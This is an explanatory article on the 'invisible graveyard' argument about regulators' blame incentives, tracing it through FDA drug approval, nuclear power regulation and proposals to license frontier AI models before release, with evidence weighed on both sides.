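# The "invisible graveyard" argument about AI regulators' incentives

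## What the argument says and where it came from

The "invisible graveyard" argument is that regulators who decide whether a new product may go on sale will refuse and delay too often if they care about blame. The public blames them for the injuries when they approve a harmful product, but hardly anyone blames them for the suffering when they keep a good one off the market. The graveyard refers to the people who died or lost out because regulators delayed or blocked a beneficial product, or because nobody ever developed it. It is invisible because nobody can say who those people are.

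Economists and libertarian writers developed the argument to criticize the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA runs the best-known system of approval regulation, in which a company may not sell a new drug until the agency has judged the test evidence and licensed the drug. Others have since used the argument against nuclear regulation and, more recently, against proposals that an agency should approve the most capable AI models before their release.

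### Two ways to be wrong

An agency with this power can err by letting a harmful product through (wrongful approval) or by blocking or delaying a beneficial one (wrongful delay). Most of the literature uses terms from statistics, calling wrongful approval a Type I error and wrongful delay a Type II error, though some works, including Mind and Market's *Over-Caution Bias and the Invisible Graveyard* (2018), swap the numbers.

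In *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay the Introduction of New Drugs*, a page on their website FDA Review, the economists Daniel Klein and Alex Tabarrok illustrate the difference in visibility with an imaginary child, Tommy of Saginaw, Michigan. If a new drug's side effects kill Tommy, reporters can film him in his hospital bed and interview his parents, and everyone can trace the death to the drug and the people who approved it. If Tommy dies of a disease that an unapproved drug would have cured, his parents and doctor probably never learn that the drug exists.

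Even well-informed parents usually couldn't tell whether a delayed drug would have saved their child. Say a disease kills 400 of every 1,000 patients and a new drug would bring that down to 300. A year without the drug means 100 more deaths per 1,000 patients, but nobody can say which 100 of the 400 dead would have lived, because the loss shows up only as a difference between two death rates. Drugs that companies never develop because testing costs too much leave even less evidence, since there is no application on file and there are no trial results.

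Victims of wrongful approval can also be hard to identify, which the argument's proponents mention less often. Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004 after a trial showed that long-term use nearly doubled the risk of heart attack or stroke. By then 20 million people had taken it, and an FDA safety official, David Graham, estimated that it had caused between 88,000 and 139,000 heart attacks and strokes, according to the Center for Progressive Reform (2005). If a drug doubles the risk of a heart attack, about half of the heart attacks among its users would have happened anyway, and no doctor can tell which half. Thalidomide's victims were easy to identify because the drug caused a rare and distinctive deformity. Victims of delay can sometimes be identified too. The Washington Times (2009) told the story of Abigail Burroughs, a 21-year-old student who died of cancer after her family spent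 seven months trying to get her an unapproved drug. A campaign group, the Abigail Alliance, was named after her. Victims of wrongful approval are probably still much more visible than victims of delay, but the difference is one of degree.

### From blame to over-regulation

To get from visibility to the conclusion that an agency should loosen its rules, the argument needs four premises:

1. Blame is asymmetric: officials suffer more for wrongful approval than for wrongful delay of equal cost.
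2. Officials respond to blame by changing what they decide.
3. No counter-pressure cancels the effect.
4. The resulting rules are stricter than is best for the public.

The best testimony for the first premise comes from Alexander Schmidt, a former FDA commissioner. *Deadly Overcaution*, an essay from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, quotes him as saying that he could not find one case in the FDA's history in which a congressional committee investigated a failure to approve a drug. He said that hearings criticizing approvals had been too frequent to count.

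As evidence that fear of blame delays approvals, Klein and Tabarrok rely on Henry Miller, a physician who worked at the FDA from 1979 to 1994. In the early 1980s his team was ready to recommend approval of genetically engineered insulin after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. His supervisor agreed that the data were compelling but refused to sign. If anything went wrong, the supervisor said, "think how bad it will look that we approved the drug so quickly." This is one anecdote from a critic of the agency, but Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015) make a similar argument in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*. They argue that the FDA puts too much weight on errors of commission compared with errors of omission, and that the wish to avoid blame makes this bias worse. If they are right, some of the overcaution would remain even if the press covered both kinds of error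 equally.

The argument doesn't depend on officials being stupid or callous. Econlib's *Scott Alexander on the FDA* quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who thinks FDA staff are doing the best they can with their mandate, given that people will demand that they be punished for a bad approval but will ignore a bad delay.

The third premise is shakier. AIDS patients organized, and in October 1988 they demonstrated at FDA headquarters. The agency had already reviewed AZT, the first AIDS drug, in 107 days. Klein and Tabarrok treat AIDS as a rare exception, and add that even then the pressure on officials was "not extreme". But the exception seems to have changed the agency. Willman (2000), in a Pulitzer-winning series for the *Los Angeles Times*, reported that demand for AIDS drugs shifted the political climate in the early 1990s. He reported that the agency then set out to become a partner of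 the industry, and that some of the drugs it approved proved lethal. ProPublica's *FDA Repays Industry by Rushing Risky Drugs to Market* makes a similar charge about later approvals. Drug companies also know which product is waiting and how much money each month of delay costs them, so they have a natural reason to lobby against it. Klein and Tabarrok reply that companies are afraid to anger the agency that will rule on their next application, and that Willman counts the deaths from approvals but not the lives that faster approval saved. The second reply is a fair criticism of Willman's verdict, but it doesn't show that the pressure he described was absent.

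If the first three premises are true, they show only that the agency is stricter than it would be if it were blamed equally for harmful approvals and harmful delays. Whether it is *too* strict depends on how strict it would otherwise have been. Companies choose which studies to run and have an incentive to present the results favorably, and a law can set a lax standard. If such factors bias the system toward approval, pressure toward caution might improve its decisions. The fourth premise therefore needs to be supported separately, by a count of the lives lost to each kind of error.

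### An invented drug

An example makes the logic easier to check. Every number in it is invented.

Suppose the agency receives a drug that has a 95% chance of saving 10,000 lives a year and a 5% chance of being harmful and killing 20,000 people. The agency could find out for certain with a one-year review. If it skipped the review and the drug was harmful, doctors would notice within the year and stop using it, so the two choices differ only in that first year.

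- Review prevents 0.05 × 20,000 = 1,000 expected deaths.
- Review costs 0.95 × 10,000 = 9,500 expected lives.

Releasing the drug at once saves 8,500 more lives than reviewing it first. But suppose an official counts each visible death, from wrongful approval, ten times and each invisible death, from waiting, once. She weighs the 1,000 deaths the review prevents as 10 × 1,000 = 10,000, which exceeds the 9,500 deaths from the delay, so she orders the review.

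Varying the 5% chance of harm shows why the first premise proves so little alone. An impartial official would order the review whenever the chance of harm exceeded one in three, while the official with the ten-to-one weighting orders it whenever the chance exceeds about 4.8%. Her bias leads to more deaths on average when the chance is between those two figures, but otherwise both officials make the same choice. We therefore can't tell from her weighting alone whether a particular review was a mistake.

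Pressure from patient groups can also change her decision. At a 5% chance of harm she is close to indifferent, and she would release the drug if they got her to weigh the deaths from delay at 1.1 instead of 1. At a 20% chance, they would have to raise that weight above 5.

The example depends most on the assumption that doctors would spot a harmful drug within a year. Klein and Tabarrok defend a similar assumption in general terms. They say that wrongful approval corrects itself because injuries bring complaints, lawsuits and medical review, while a good drug stuck at the agency prompts no such response. Vioxx is an awkward case for them, since 20 million people had taken the drug before the correction came. If the harmful drug in the example went unnoticed for ten years and killed 20,000 people a year, the review would prevent 10,000 expected deaths and cause 9,500, and the official would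 be right to order it.

### Thalidomide and the 1962 amendments

The FDA owes much of its present power to thalidomide, a drug that went on sale in Germany in 1957 as an unusually safe sedative and was later sold in more than 40 countries. *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* reports that it caused over ten thousand birth defects worldwide. A company applied to sell it in the United States in 1960. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, held up the application while she looked into reports of nerve damage, and news of the birth defects ended the company's attempt in 1961. About 20,000 American patients had already taken the drug in trials, and the FDA links it to the births of 17 deformed infants in the country. Kelsey received a presidential gold medal for her part in keeping the drug off the market, while few regulators have received a comparable reward for approving one.

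Congress responded with the Kefauver-Harris amendments, which both houses passed unanimously in October 1962. Until then, a company could sell a new drug once it had submitted safety data, unless the FDA objected. The amendments required companies to wait for the FDA's approval. *New Rules for New Drugs*, an article in the *Milbank Quarterly*, notes that this gave reviewers more responsibility for each decision. It also exposed them to more blame, since a bad drug could no longer reach the market just because no official had objected.

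The amendments also required companies to prove in adequate and well-controlled studies that a drug worked, where the earlier law had asked only about safety. This requirement grew out of Senator Estes Kefauver's hearings on drug prices and the poor science behind many drugs, and thalidomide gave Congress an opening to act. Critics have long found the requirement an odd response to thalidomide, because the concern about that drug was its safety, and the FDA had kept it out with the powers it already had. When the FDA later reviewed the drugs it had approved between 1938 and 1962, it judged about a third of them ineffective. Patients who took an ineffective drug in place of a working one were about as invisible as the people in the graveyard, which complicates the argument's division between seen and unseen victims.

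### The economists' critique

The average review time rose from seven months in 1962 to thirty in 1967, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman published a study concluding that the amendments had sharply cut the number of new drugs without making the remaining ones noticeably better. *Theory, Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm*, another page of FDA Review, calls it the first serious cost-benefit study of the agency. Others measured the "drug lag", the extra time Americans waited for medicines already on sale in Europe. In 1999 Milton Friedman summarized the incentive argument in a sentence quoted in Reason's *The COVID Reckoning Doesn't Go Far Enough* (2026): "The pressure on the FDA is always to be late in approving". "Always" is too strong, because AIDS activists had successfully pressed the agency to move faster a decade earlier.

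FDA Review, which Klein and Tabarrok edit for the Independent Institute, a libertarian think tank, combined this work into one argument. They compare American drugs before and after 1962, American drugs with European ones, and a drug's approved uses with its "off-label" uses, which the FDA never reviewed. Doctors may legally prescribe drugs off-label and often do. The antibiotic amoxicillin, for example, went through the full set of trials for respiratory infections but none of the FDA's effectiveness trials for stomach ulcers. Even so, a doctor who never considered antibiotics for an ulcer would look negligent. Klein and Tabarrok ask why the FDA should require proof of effectiveness for a drug's first use if doctors can judge effectiveness without the FDA in these cases. One answer is that an off-label drug has already passed trials for another use, and doctors draw on what those trials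 showed about doses and side effects.

Klein and Tabarrok want testing to be voluntary; they do not object to testing itself. Marginal Revolution, the blog Tabarrok writes with Tyler Cowen, has relayed a proposal for a market in which companies could sell untested drugs under the label "Not FDA Approved". Part of their case is unrelated to blame. Patients differ in what they need and which risks they will accept, and even an official with perfect incentives would be making one decision for all of them.

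### Who named the graveyard

The argument is older than the phrase "invisible graveyard". Reason links it to the nineteenth-century French economist Frédéric Bastiat, who contrasted "the seen and the unseen". The economist and columnist Walter Williams made the whole argument in Capitalism Magazine's *Death by the FDA* (2002), where he wrote that "the victims are invisible". He repeated it almost word for word in a 2010 column, but neither passage uses the graveyard metaphor.

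The Mind and Market post credits Williams with the phrase, based on a 2018 column in The Daily Signal. But Williams introduced it there as an existing term. The phrase was in print by May 2009, when The Washington Times quoted Bart Madden, a policy adviser at the free-market Heartland Institute, on patients who die without access to new drugs: "The result is an invisible graveyard of enormous size." Madden had made the same complaint about blame in *Breaking the FDA Monopoly* (2004). He is the most likely originator, though someone may have used the phrase earlier.

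Tabarrok did the most to spread the idea of the invisible graveyard. In a 2015 blog post, reprinted in FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), he wrote that if the FDA rejects a useful drug, "people die but the bodies are buried in an invisible graveyard." In Marginal Revolution's *The Invisible Graveyard is Invisible No More* (2021), he defined it as "the place they buried people killed by FDA delay" and recalled that only a few people, mostly libertarians, used to be able to see it.

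In the 2021 post, Tabarrok argued that COVID-19 had changed this. Mainstream columnists were attacking the FDA for its slowness on home tests, and he had been posting a running count of Americans who had died of COVID since Pfizer applied for authorization of its vaccine. The count, which stood at 14,696 at one point in December 2020, included everyone who died of the disease in that period. Faster authorization would have saved only some of them, because doses were scarce and protection takes weeks to build. But if he is right that ordinary voters had begun to notice deaths from delay, the blame asymmetry is less fixed than people making the argument usually assume, and it may shrink most in an emergency, when everyone knows which product is awaiting authorization.

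## The evidence from drug approval and nuclear power

An official's fear of blame is hard to measure, so economists have mostly tested the argument's fourth premise, that the rules are stricter than is best for the public. They have done this by counting new drugs, months of review and deaths. Political scientists have done more to test how officials respond to pressure.

### Fewer drugs after 1962

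Peltzman used data from 1948 to 1962 to model how many new drugs would reach the American market each year. The model's main input was the size of the prescription market two years earlier, because a larger market gave companies more reason to invest in research, and drugs took about two years to develop at the time. The model fitted the years before the 1962 amendments well. For the years after, it predicted an average of 41 new drugs a year, but companies introduced only 16, according to *Theory, Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm*. Peltzman put the cost of the amendments to consumers at $350–450 million and the benefit at $100 million.

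These figures assume that the amendments caused the whole shortfall, which is doubtful. Gieringer (1985), himself a critic of the FDA, points out in *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval* that the decline began some months before the amendments took effect and that other countries saw a similar one. Companies may also have become more careful on their own after thalidomide. Peltzman also valued drugs by what companies earned from them, but worthless patent medicines have often earned a lot. The direction of his result has held up better than its size. Steven Wiggins, using only data from the 1970s, estimated that regulation cut the introduction of new drugs by 60%.

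### Where the beta-blocker figures come from

Gieringer tried to count lives instead of dollars. He took the fall in American death rates from diseases such as stroke and tuberculosis between 1950 and 1977, and asked medical experts how much of it was due to drugs. He calculated that a one-year delay in those benefits would cause 37,000 to 76,000 deaths per decade. His estimates ranged from 21,000 to 120,000 when he allowed for shorter and longer delays. To estimate the benefit of the FDA's extra caution, he looked at drug disasters in countries with looser rules, and estimated that the caution prevented 5,000 to 10,000 casualties per decade.

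The gap is large, but Gieringer concedes that most of the fall in deaths came from drugs that the FDA approved before 1962, when its delays were short. His method also assumes that approving a drug a year later postpones all its benefits by a year. But doctors underused drugs for high blood pressure for more than a decade after the first approvals, until public education campaigns changed their habits, so in that case the approval date mattered less than he assumes.

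His most specific example is beta-blockers, heart drugs that reduce the risk of dying from a second heart attack. Critics of the FDA have repeated some version of this example for decades, with death tolls that range from about 4,000 to 100,000. Gieringer's version starts from an estimate by the FDA itself. When the agency approved the beta-blocker timolol for this use in November 1981, it estimated that the drug could save 6,500 to 10,000 lives a year. The death toll then depends on when the delay began:

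- The trial that persuaded the FDA had appeared seven months earlier. Counting from then gives about 4,000 to 5,800 deaths.
- Some clinical evidence existed by 1974. Counting from then gives 45,000 to 70,000.

The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Drug Approvals and Deadly Delays* starts from a higher figure, up to 17,000 lives a year, and reaches 100,000.

The seven-year delay attributed to the FDA includes the time researchers needed to run the decisive trial. The agency may have been responsible for some of that time, since it held up beta-blockers over a possible cancer risk and, as Econlib notes, ordered long animal studies to investigate. But another beta-blocker, propranolol, had been on sale since 1968. Doctors could have prescribed it off-label to these patients, though most were reluctant to.

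The pharmacologist William Wardell separately estimated that the beta-blocker practolol could save 10,000 American lives a year. Practolol also appears in Gieringer's table of drug disasters, with about 1,000 casualties in Britain between 1969 and 1975. The seven-month figure is the easiest to defend, although it assumes that every eligible patient would have received timolol at once. Even a few thousand deaths from a single review would exceed the toll of most disasters in the table.

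If stricter American regulation had made drugs much safer, the US should have had to withdraw a smaller share of its approved drugs than other countries did. *Theory, Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* cites a comparison in which safety problems led to the withdrawal of about 3% of approved drugs in the United States, 3% in Spain and 4% in Britain. This is decent evidence against the stricter system, although each withdrawal counts the same whether the drug harmed ten people or ten thousand.

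### What happened when reviews got faster

In 1992 Congress let the FDA collect fees from drug companies, and in return the agency committed to review deadlines. Since 1997 the usual deadline has been ten months, or six for priority drugs. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

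Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, used drug sales, review times and withdrawals to estimate the value of the change. They found that earlier access saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 life-years. They estimated that at most 56,000 life-years were lost, and called this an extreme upper bound because they had attributed every later withdrawal to the fees and assumed that the withdrawn drugs had helped nobody.

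Philipson and colleagues' estimate of the harms probably isn't an upper bound, because it relied on reports that patients, doctors and companies chose to send to the FDA, and people never report most side effects. Those reports gave 1,349 deaths from Vioxx. Graham's much higher estimate came from comparing Vioxx users with users of similar painkillers in the records of a Californian health plan. His team estimated that 44% of cases were fatal, so even the low end of his range of cases implies about 38,700 deaths. At 16.2 lost years per death, the figure Philipson and colleagues used, Vioxx alone caused the loss of about 627,000 life-years, twice their highest estimate of the life-years gained.

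This doesn't prove that the fees did more harm than good. An FDA official, Sandra Kweder, objected that Graham's estimate of deaths came from a model built on assumptions, and a slower FDA might have approved Vioxx anyway. But the harm from one widely used drug can outweigh the benefits of years of faster approvals, so the results of a study covering a few years will depend heavily on whether those years include such a drug.

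Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter, with Jerry Avorn and Evan Zucker, studied the effect of deadlines using approval times for all new molecular entities (roughly, drugs with a new active ingredient) that the FDA reviewed between 1950 and 2004 (Harvard Magazine, *Prescription for Error?*, 2008). Carpenter said the agency approved many drugs "right up against the deadline" (Harvard News Office, 2008). They reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of a later safety withdrawal of drugs approved at other times. The confidence interval was wide (1.3 to 27.8) because withdrawals are rare, and FDA staff disputed some of the data. The comparison group included drugs approved well ahead of their deadlines, so the result is evidence against rushing at the last minute more than against speed in general.

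### One threshold for every disease

*Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) examines how strict the FDA should be for each disease, while the studies above all examine whether it is too strict overall.

In a standard trial, some patients get the new drug and others get a placebo or the existing treatment. The drug passes if it beats the alternative by a margin that a useless drug would reach by luck at most 2.5% of the time. Raising the 2.5% lets through more useless drugs but rejects fewer good ones. Isakov and colleagues looked for the threshold and trial size that minimize expected harm, which is roughly:

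P(drug is useless) × α × harm of approving it + P(drug works) × β × harm of rejecting it

Here α is the chance that a useless drug passes and β is the chance that a working drug fails. The analysis also counts the harm to patients who receive ineffective treatment during the trial. It bases its estimates of harm on U.S. data on the death and disability each disease causes, and assumes that useless drugs have side effects.

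For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, the best threshold was between 23.9% and 27.8%, about ten times looser than the usual one. For prostate cancer it was 1.2% to 1.5%, so the usual threshold was too lax. In the earlier working paper, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) found best thresholds of 16.6% for cirrhosis of the liver and 8.1% for heart disease caused by high blood pressure. They called it "uninformed and vacuous" to criticize the agency as too strict or too lax without specifying the disease's burden.

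The FDA has been stricter than the 2.5% figure suggests, because it traditionally required two successful trials. If a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of passing each trial, its chance of passing both is 0.0625%, or one in 1,600. A working drug with the usual 80% chance of passing each trial would pass both only 64% of the time. By this rough comparison, the old standard was too strict even for prostate cancer.

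In February 2026 the FDA made one such trial the default. Two of its officials, Marty Makary and Vinay Prasad, argued that biological evidence now offers other ways to check a result, BioPharma Dive reported. They also said that a single trial can cost $30–150 million, according to RAPS's *Experts react to FDA's shift*, and denied that the agency was relaxing its standards. Draft guidance followed in June. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) suggests that it may leave the FDA having to justify any demand for a second trial. The agency had also issued draft guidance in January on Bayesian trials, which combine new results with earlier evidence. *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026) notes with some disappointment that the first design method offered there is still to set a fixed rate of wrongful approval.

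In May 2026, the surgical oncologist David Gorski responded on Science-Based Medicine to critics who want to abolish the efficacy requirement. His best argument is that patients can't judge drugs the way they judge restaurants, because a patient who recovers after taking a pill often can't tell whether the pill did it. User ratings therefore can't replace controlled trials, and insurers can't fill the gap because they rely on the same trials to decide what to cover. This is a serious problem for Klein and Tabarrok's view that wrongful approvals correct themselves, at least when the drug is useless but not obviously harmful. It has less bearing on whether the FDA should demand one trial or two. Gorski also suspects that Philipson and colleagues mistook correlation for causation, though he grants that studies disagree about whether faster approval led to more side effects.

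### Pressure in both directions

Carpenter, who has since written with Carson Ezell about approval regulation for AI, also tested whether anyone notices delay. In a 2002 article he analyzed how long the FDA took to review 450 drugs between 1977 and 2000. Reviews were faster when a disease got more press coverage and when the richest organization representing its patients had more money. If he is right, the blame asymmetry varies by disease. Unlike breast cancer patients, people with a rare illness and no organization are still close to invisible.

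The FDA has also faced pressure against delay. In 1972 it transferred a reviewer, John Nestor, out of a unit that had approved no new chemical entities in four years. Ralph Nader's Health Research Group defended his record and helped him get the transfer overturned, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute. In 1979, five years after Schmidt's complaint about one-sided hearings, Congress held hearings on the drug lag, and the FDA responded with a fast track for important drugs. The fast track included the arthritis drug Oraflex, which its maker had to withdraw in 1982 after deaths in Britain and the United States, and critics again called for stricter rules. During the pandemic the agency moved quickly on vaccines, with what *Peltzman Revisited* calls "unprecedented net benefits".

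Pressure for speed can also produce a bad approval. In 2019 Biogen stopped two large trials of the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab because an early analysis suggested it would fail. With fuller data, one trial showed slower decline at the high dose and the other showed no benefit. None of the FDA's eleven outside advisers would accept the positive trial as primary evidence that the drug worked. The Alzheimer's Association campaigned for approval, and in June 2021 the FDA approved the drug because it cleared a protein called amyloid from the brain, which the agency thought reasonably likely to help patients. Three advisers resigned, and Biogen dropped the drug in 2024. Two House committees investigated the approval, as Schmidt would have predicted, but the prospect of blame hadn't stopped officials from granting it.

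In *The Proper Role of the FDA for the 21st Century*, Gulfo, Briggeman and Roberts (2016) attribute the agency's strictness to fear of blame. As evidence, they cite its increasing demand for proof that patients live longer or better, when the law requires only proof that a drug is safe and has a specific effect. Officials could also want that proof for scientific reasons, because a drug can improve a test result without helping the patient.

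### Nuclear power and "reasonably achievable"

When a regulator makes nuclear power too slow or expensive, utilities usually burn more coal or gas instead. The victims of wrongful delay are the people who breathe the pollution, and none of them can trace an illness to a reactor that was never built.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) limits the radiation dose that a plant may give its workers and the public. Plants must also keep doses below those limits "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). ALARA reflects the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose, however small the dose. On that assumption, any further reduction has some benefit, so a plant must keep reducing doses until further reductions are no longer "reasonably" achievable.

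Jack Devanney, an engineer, argues in *Why Nuclear Power Has Been a Flop* (2020) that this lets costs rise without limit. If gas power costs 6 cents per kilowatt-hour and a better reactor design brings nuclear power down to 4, the regulator can demand another 2 cents' worth of protection and still call it reasonable, because nuclear power would cost no more than gas. New requirements use up the savings each time, so nuclear power never gets cheaper than its competitors.

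"Without limit" overstates the rule. The NRC's definition of ALARA requires plants to weigh costs against benefits, and in 1975 the agency set a figure of $1,000 per person-rem (one unit of radiation dose to one person) for deciding whether equipment to reduce routine releases was worth buying. It has since raised the figure. Devanney could reply that the formula doesn't control what inspectors ask for in practice. The bigger problem for his argument is that much of a reactor's safety cost comes from preventing and containing accidents, while ALARA mainly governs routine exposure.

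### Why reactors became expensive

Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus (2016) collected construction costs for 349 reactors in seven countries, 58% of all those built worldwide. American costs rose steeply from the late 1960s, but costs rose much more slowly in several other countries and fell in South Korea. South Korea regulates reactors too, so safety regulation doesn't have to make costs rise steeply, though the American way of regulating might. The study used "overnight" costs, which leave out interest during construction, one of the main ways in which delay costs money.

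Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) broke down the costs of American nuclear plants. "Soft" costs such as supervising workers accounted for more than half of the rise in costs between 1976 and 1987. The cost of the containment building more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that. On recent projects, workers were up to 13 times less productive than the industry had expected.

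Regulation could still have caused half or more of the increase, because some of its costs are counted as supervision and low productivity. When a rule changes in the middle of construction, for example, engineers redraw the plans while crews wait. Regulation clearly explains some of the American increase, but we can't tell how much from either study.

### Deaths from having fewer reactors

Several studies estimate the deaths that followed when countries turned away from nuclear power:

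- Alexey Makarin, Nancy Qian and Shaoda Wang (2024) estimate that the slowdown in building reactors after Chernobyl cost 318 million life-years worldwide through air pollution.
- Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimate that Germany's nuclear phase-out after Fukushima caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mostly because coal plants ran more.
- Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi found that Japan's reactor shutdowns raised electricity prices, so people heated their homes less. They attribute at least 1,280 deaths to this between 2011 and 2014.

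The accidents themselves killed far fewer people. The Chernobyl Forum, a group of UN agencies and governments, projected up to 4,000 eventual deaths among the people most exposed. Japan's government has attributed one death at Fukushima to radiation and more than 2,000 to the evacuation and its aftermath.

The Chernobyl estimate depends on a guess about how many reactors countries would otherwise have built. Even if all three estimates are right, they are mostly evidence about voters and politicians. Germany's parliament, not its nuclear regulator, chose the phase-out. The public reacted far more strongly to a visible accident than to coal smoke, as the blame asymmetry would predict, but a less fearful regulator wouldn't have kept the German reactors open.

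Supporters of strict nuclear regulation argued that a few decades without a major accident are weak evidence about a disaster that might happen once in a thousand years, and that a meltdown could force a whole region to evacuate. The NRC added requirements on these grounds after Three Mile Island in 1979 and again after Fukushima. Critics reply that even Chernobyl, where the reactor had no Western-style containment building, killed fewer people than coal does in an ordinary year. But strict rules may be part of the reason Western reactors have a good record, so that record can't show that the rules were unnecessary.

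### Reform of the nuclear regulator

The politics of nuclear regulation have since changed. The ADVANCE Act, which President Biden signed in July 2024, required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not "unnecessarily limit" nuclear power or its benefits to society. It also lowered fees for developers of advanced reactors and set a 25-month timetable for licensing some reactors at existing sites.

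In May 2025 President Trump went further, ordering the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months and to reconsider both ALARA and the linear no-threshold model, with final rules due by November 2026. In the order he accused the agency of protecting Americans from remote risks while ignoring the harm caused by its caution, which is close to the invisible graveyard argument. In June 2025 he fired a commissioner, Christopher Hanson. That December the NRC's staff finished the safety review of TerraPower's reactor in Wyoming in about 18 months instead of the planned 27. In January 2026 the Energy Department, which can authorize some test reactors without the NRC, dropped ALARA from its own rules. No utility has yet finished a reactor licensed under the new deadlines, so their effect on costs is unknown.

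### Which premises hold

In the 1960s and 1970s, FDA officials were blamed more for approving harmful drugs than for delaying useful ones, and this is probably still true for diseases without organized patients. Officials do respond to pressure, but the bunching of approvals before deadlines and the aducanumab case suggest that this includes pressure to approve. The argument's premise that nothing offsets the uneven blame has been weak since the AIDS protests and the introduction of user fees. The FDA has probably been too strict about drugs for deadly diseases with no good treatment, but studies of faster review don't settle whether it is too strict about drugs as a whole.

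The blame asymmetry is stronger in nuclear power than in drug approval, because people harmed by coal smoke have no delayed application to campaign over. Until recently, the regulator was also under less pressure to speed up. There is less direct evidence that fear of blame drove the NRC's decisions, and Devanney's account of ALARA is plausible but largely untested. The deaths from burning coal are a good reason to think countries built too few reactors. It is much less clear how many of those deaths regulators are responsible for, since construction problems, voters and parliaments also kept reactors from being built or running.

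## The case against requiring approval before AI models are released

Approval regulation for AI would require a company to get an agency's license before releasing a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at the time). No US law requires this. Some policymakers suggested it in 2023, and a senior White House official raised it again in May 2026.

Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* (2026) is the critics' most direct use of the invisible graveyard argument. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson probably wrote it, since it refers to R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"* (2023) as its authors' earlier work. Chilson heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute and was chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission. The essay opens with the FDA's delays in approving beta-blockers and blames them on the agency's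 incentives. The death toll from those delays is much less certain than the essay suggests. The essay argues that an AI agency would have the same incentives, and gives several reasons why its delays would do more damage.

### What a delay would cost

A drug treats one disease or a few, while a general-purpose model can help read scans, find security holes, detect fraud and match patients to clinical trials. An agency that holds back such a model delays all of these uses at once. Out of Control concludes that this could do more harm than delaying a treatment, and could even "slow or stop progress across the entire economy."

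The word "stop" is hard to defend, because people would still have the previous model during a delay. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new model is worth $110 billion a month to its users and the model it replaces is worth $100 billion. A three-month delay then costs them $30 billion, rather than the $330 billion they would lose if they had no model at all. By contrast, a patient with an untreatable disease has no earlier treatment to use while waiting for a new drug. The critics' argument is stronger if AI improves faster, because each new model is then a bigger improvement on the last.

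The essay also compares the 10–15 years it takes to develop a drug with the 10–15 months for which a typical AI model is current. But the 10–15 years run from discovery to registration, and most of that time isn't FDA review, which now usually has a ten-month deadline. The corrected comparison still supports the case against requiring approval, because a ten-month review would use up most or all of a model's useful life. A 90-day review would use up 20–30% of it, and a 30-day review 7–10%.

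Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, argues in a passage quoted by Willison (2026) that a developer earns back much of a model's cost in the few months before competitors catch up, so every week of delay shortens that period. His argument is most convincing if some competitors don't have to wait, such as a Chinese company outside the agency's reach. If every developer waits equally long, that period is mostly postponed rather than shortened, and the developer loses less than Ball suggests.

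### Large firms, speech and proof of safety

Critics also expect an approval requirement to protect large companies, which can afford lawyers and survive a delay. AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* notes that economists were less surprised than most when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the Senate for AI licensing in 2023. An agency could reduce some of this advantage by licensing only frontier models, which few startups can afford to train. That would help less if an open-source developer had a very capable model but no revenue to pay for a review.

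Apart from the argument about blame, Out of Control argues that AI models produce speech, so requiring a license for them may be an unconstitutional prior restraint. AEI also doubts that an agency could certify a model as safe when its developers can't predict or eliminate its false statements. If that's right, an agency that literally required proof of safety would approve no models.

### Earlier critics

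In *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, Maxwell Tabarrok (2024) argues that even people who think AI companies are endangering the world shouldn't want governments to take charge of AI. Most of the harm from a global catastrophe would fall outside any one country and after the next election, so officials have little reason to prevent it. They have much stronger reasons to build military AI and to protect organized groups such as copyright holders. He thinks the result would probably resemble what happened with nuclear technology, when governments restricted civilian reactors while racing to build bombs.

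Tabarrok also warns that good rules can become harmful. Environmentalists won the National Environmental Policy Act in the 1970s, and he says it now delays solar and wind farms while exempting oil and gas. One reader, posting as tlevin, objected that this shows only that governments regulate AI badly by default, not that pushing for specific rules does harm. Tabarrok answered that campaigns built on fear of AI can also help bad policies along. That is plausible, but as tlevin replied, Tabarrok would have to show that such failures are more common or more relevant than successes like the bans on leaded gasoline. Another reader, David Mathers, pointed out that slowing commercial AI would also slow military AI, because companies do much of the basic science.

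His theory is hard to reconcile with the invisible graveyard argument that officials worry too much about disasters. Both can be true if officials fear the harms that someone could trace to them while they are in office and neglect the rest. Such an agency would be too strict about a chatbot that gives bad medical advice and too lax about a catastrophe ten years away. Loosening all its rules would fix the first problem but make the second worse.

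The economist John Cochrane opposes any regulation in advance. Sooran's *Cochrane's Law* quotes an earlier essay in which he wrote that "nobody has ever foreseen" the social and political consequences of a new technology. On the Cato Institute podcast *AI Must We Act Now*, he adds that supporters of an FDA-style regulator haven't identified the market failure it would correct, and that officials would use it for censorship. He would rather fix problems as they appear, as people did with early aircraft. Safety advocates think some AI failures might leave nobody able to fix them. Cochrane's point about foresight also applies to AI's benefits, so it weakens confident claims about the harm a delay would do.

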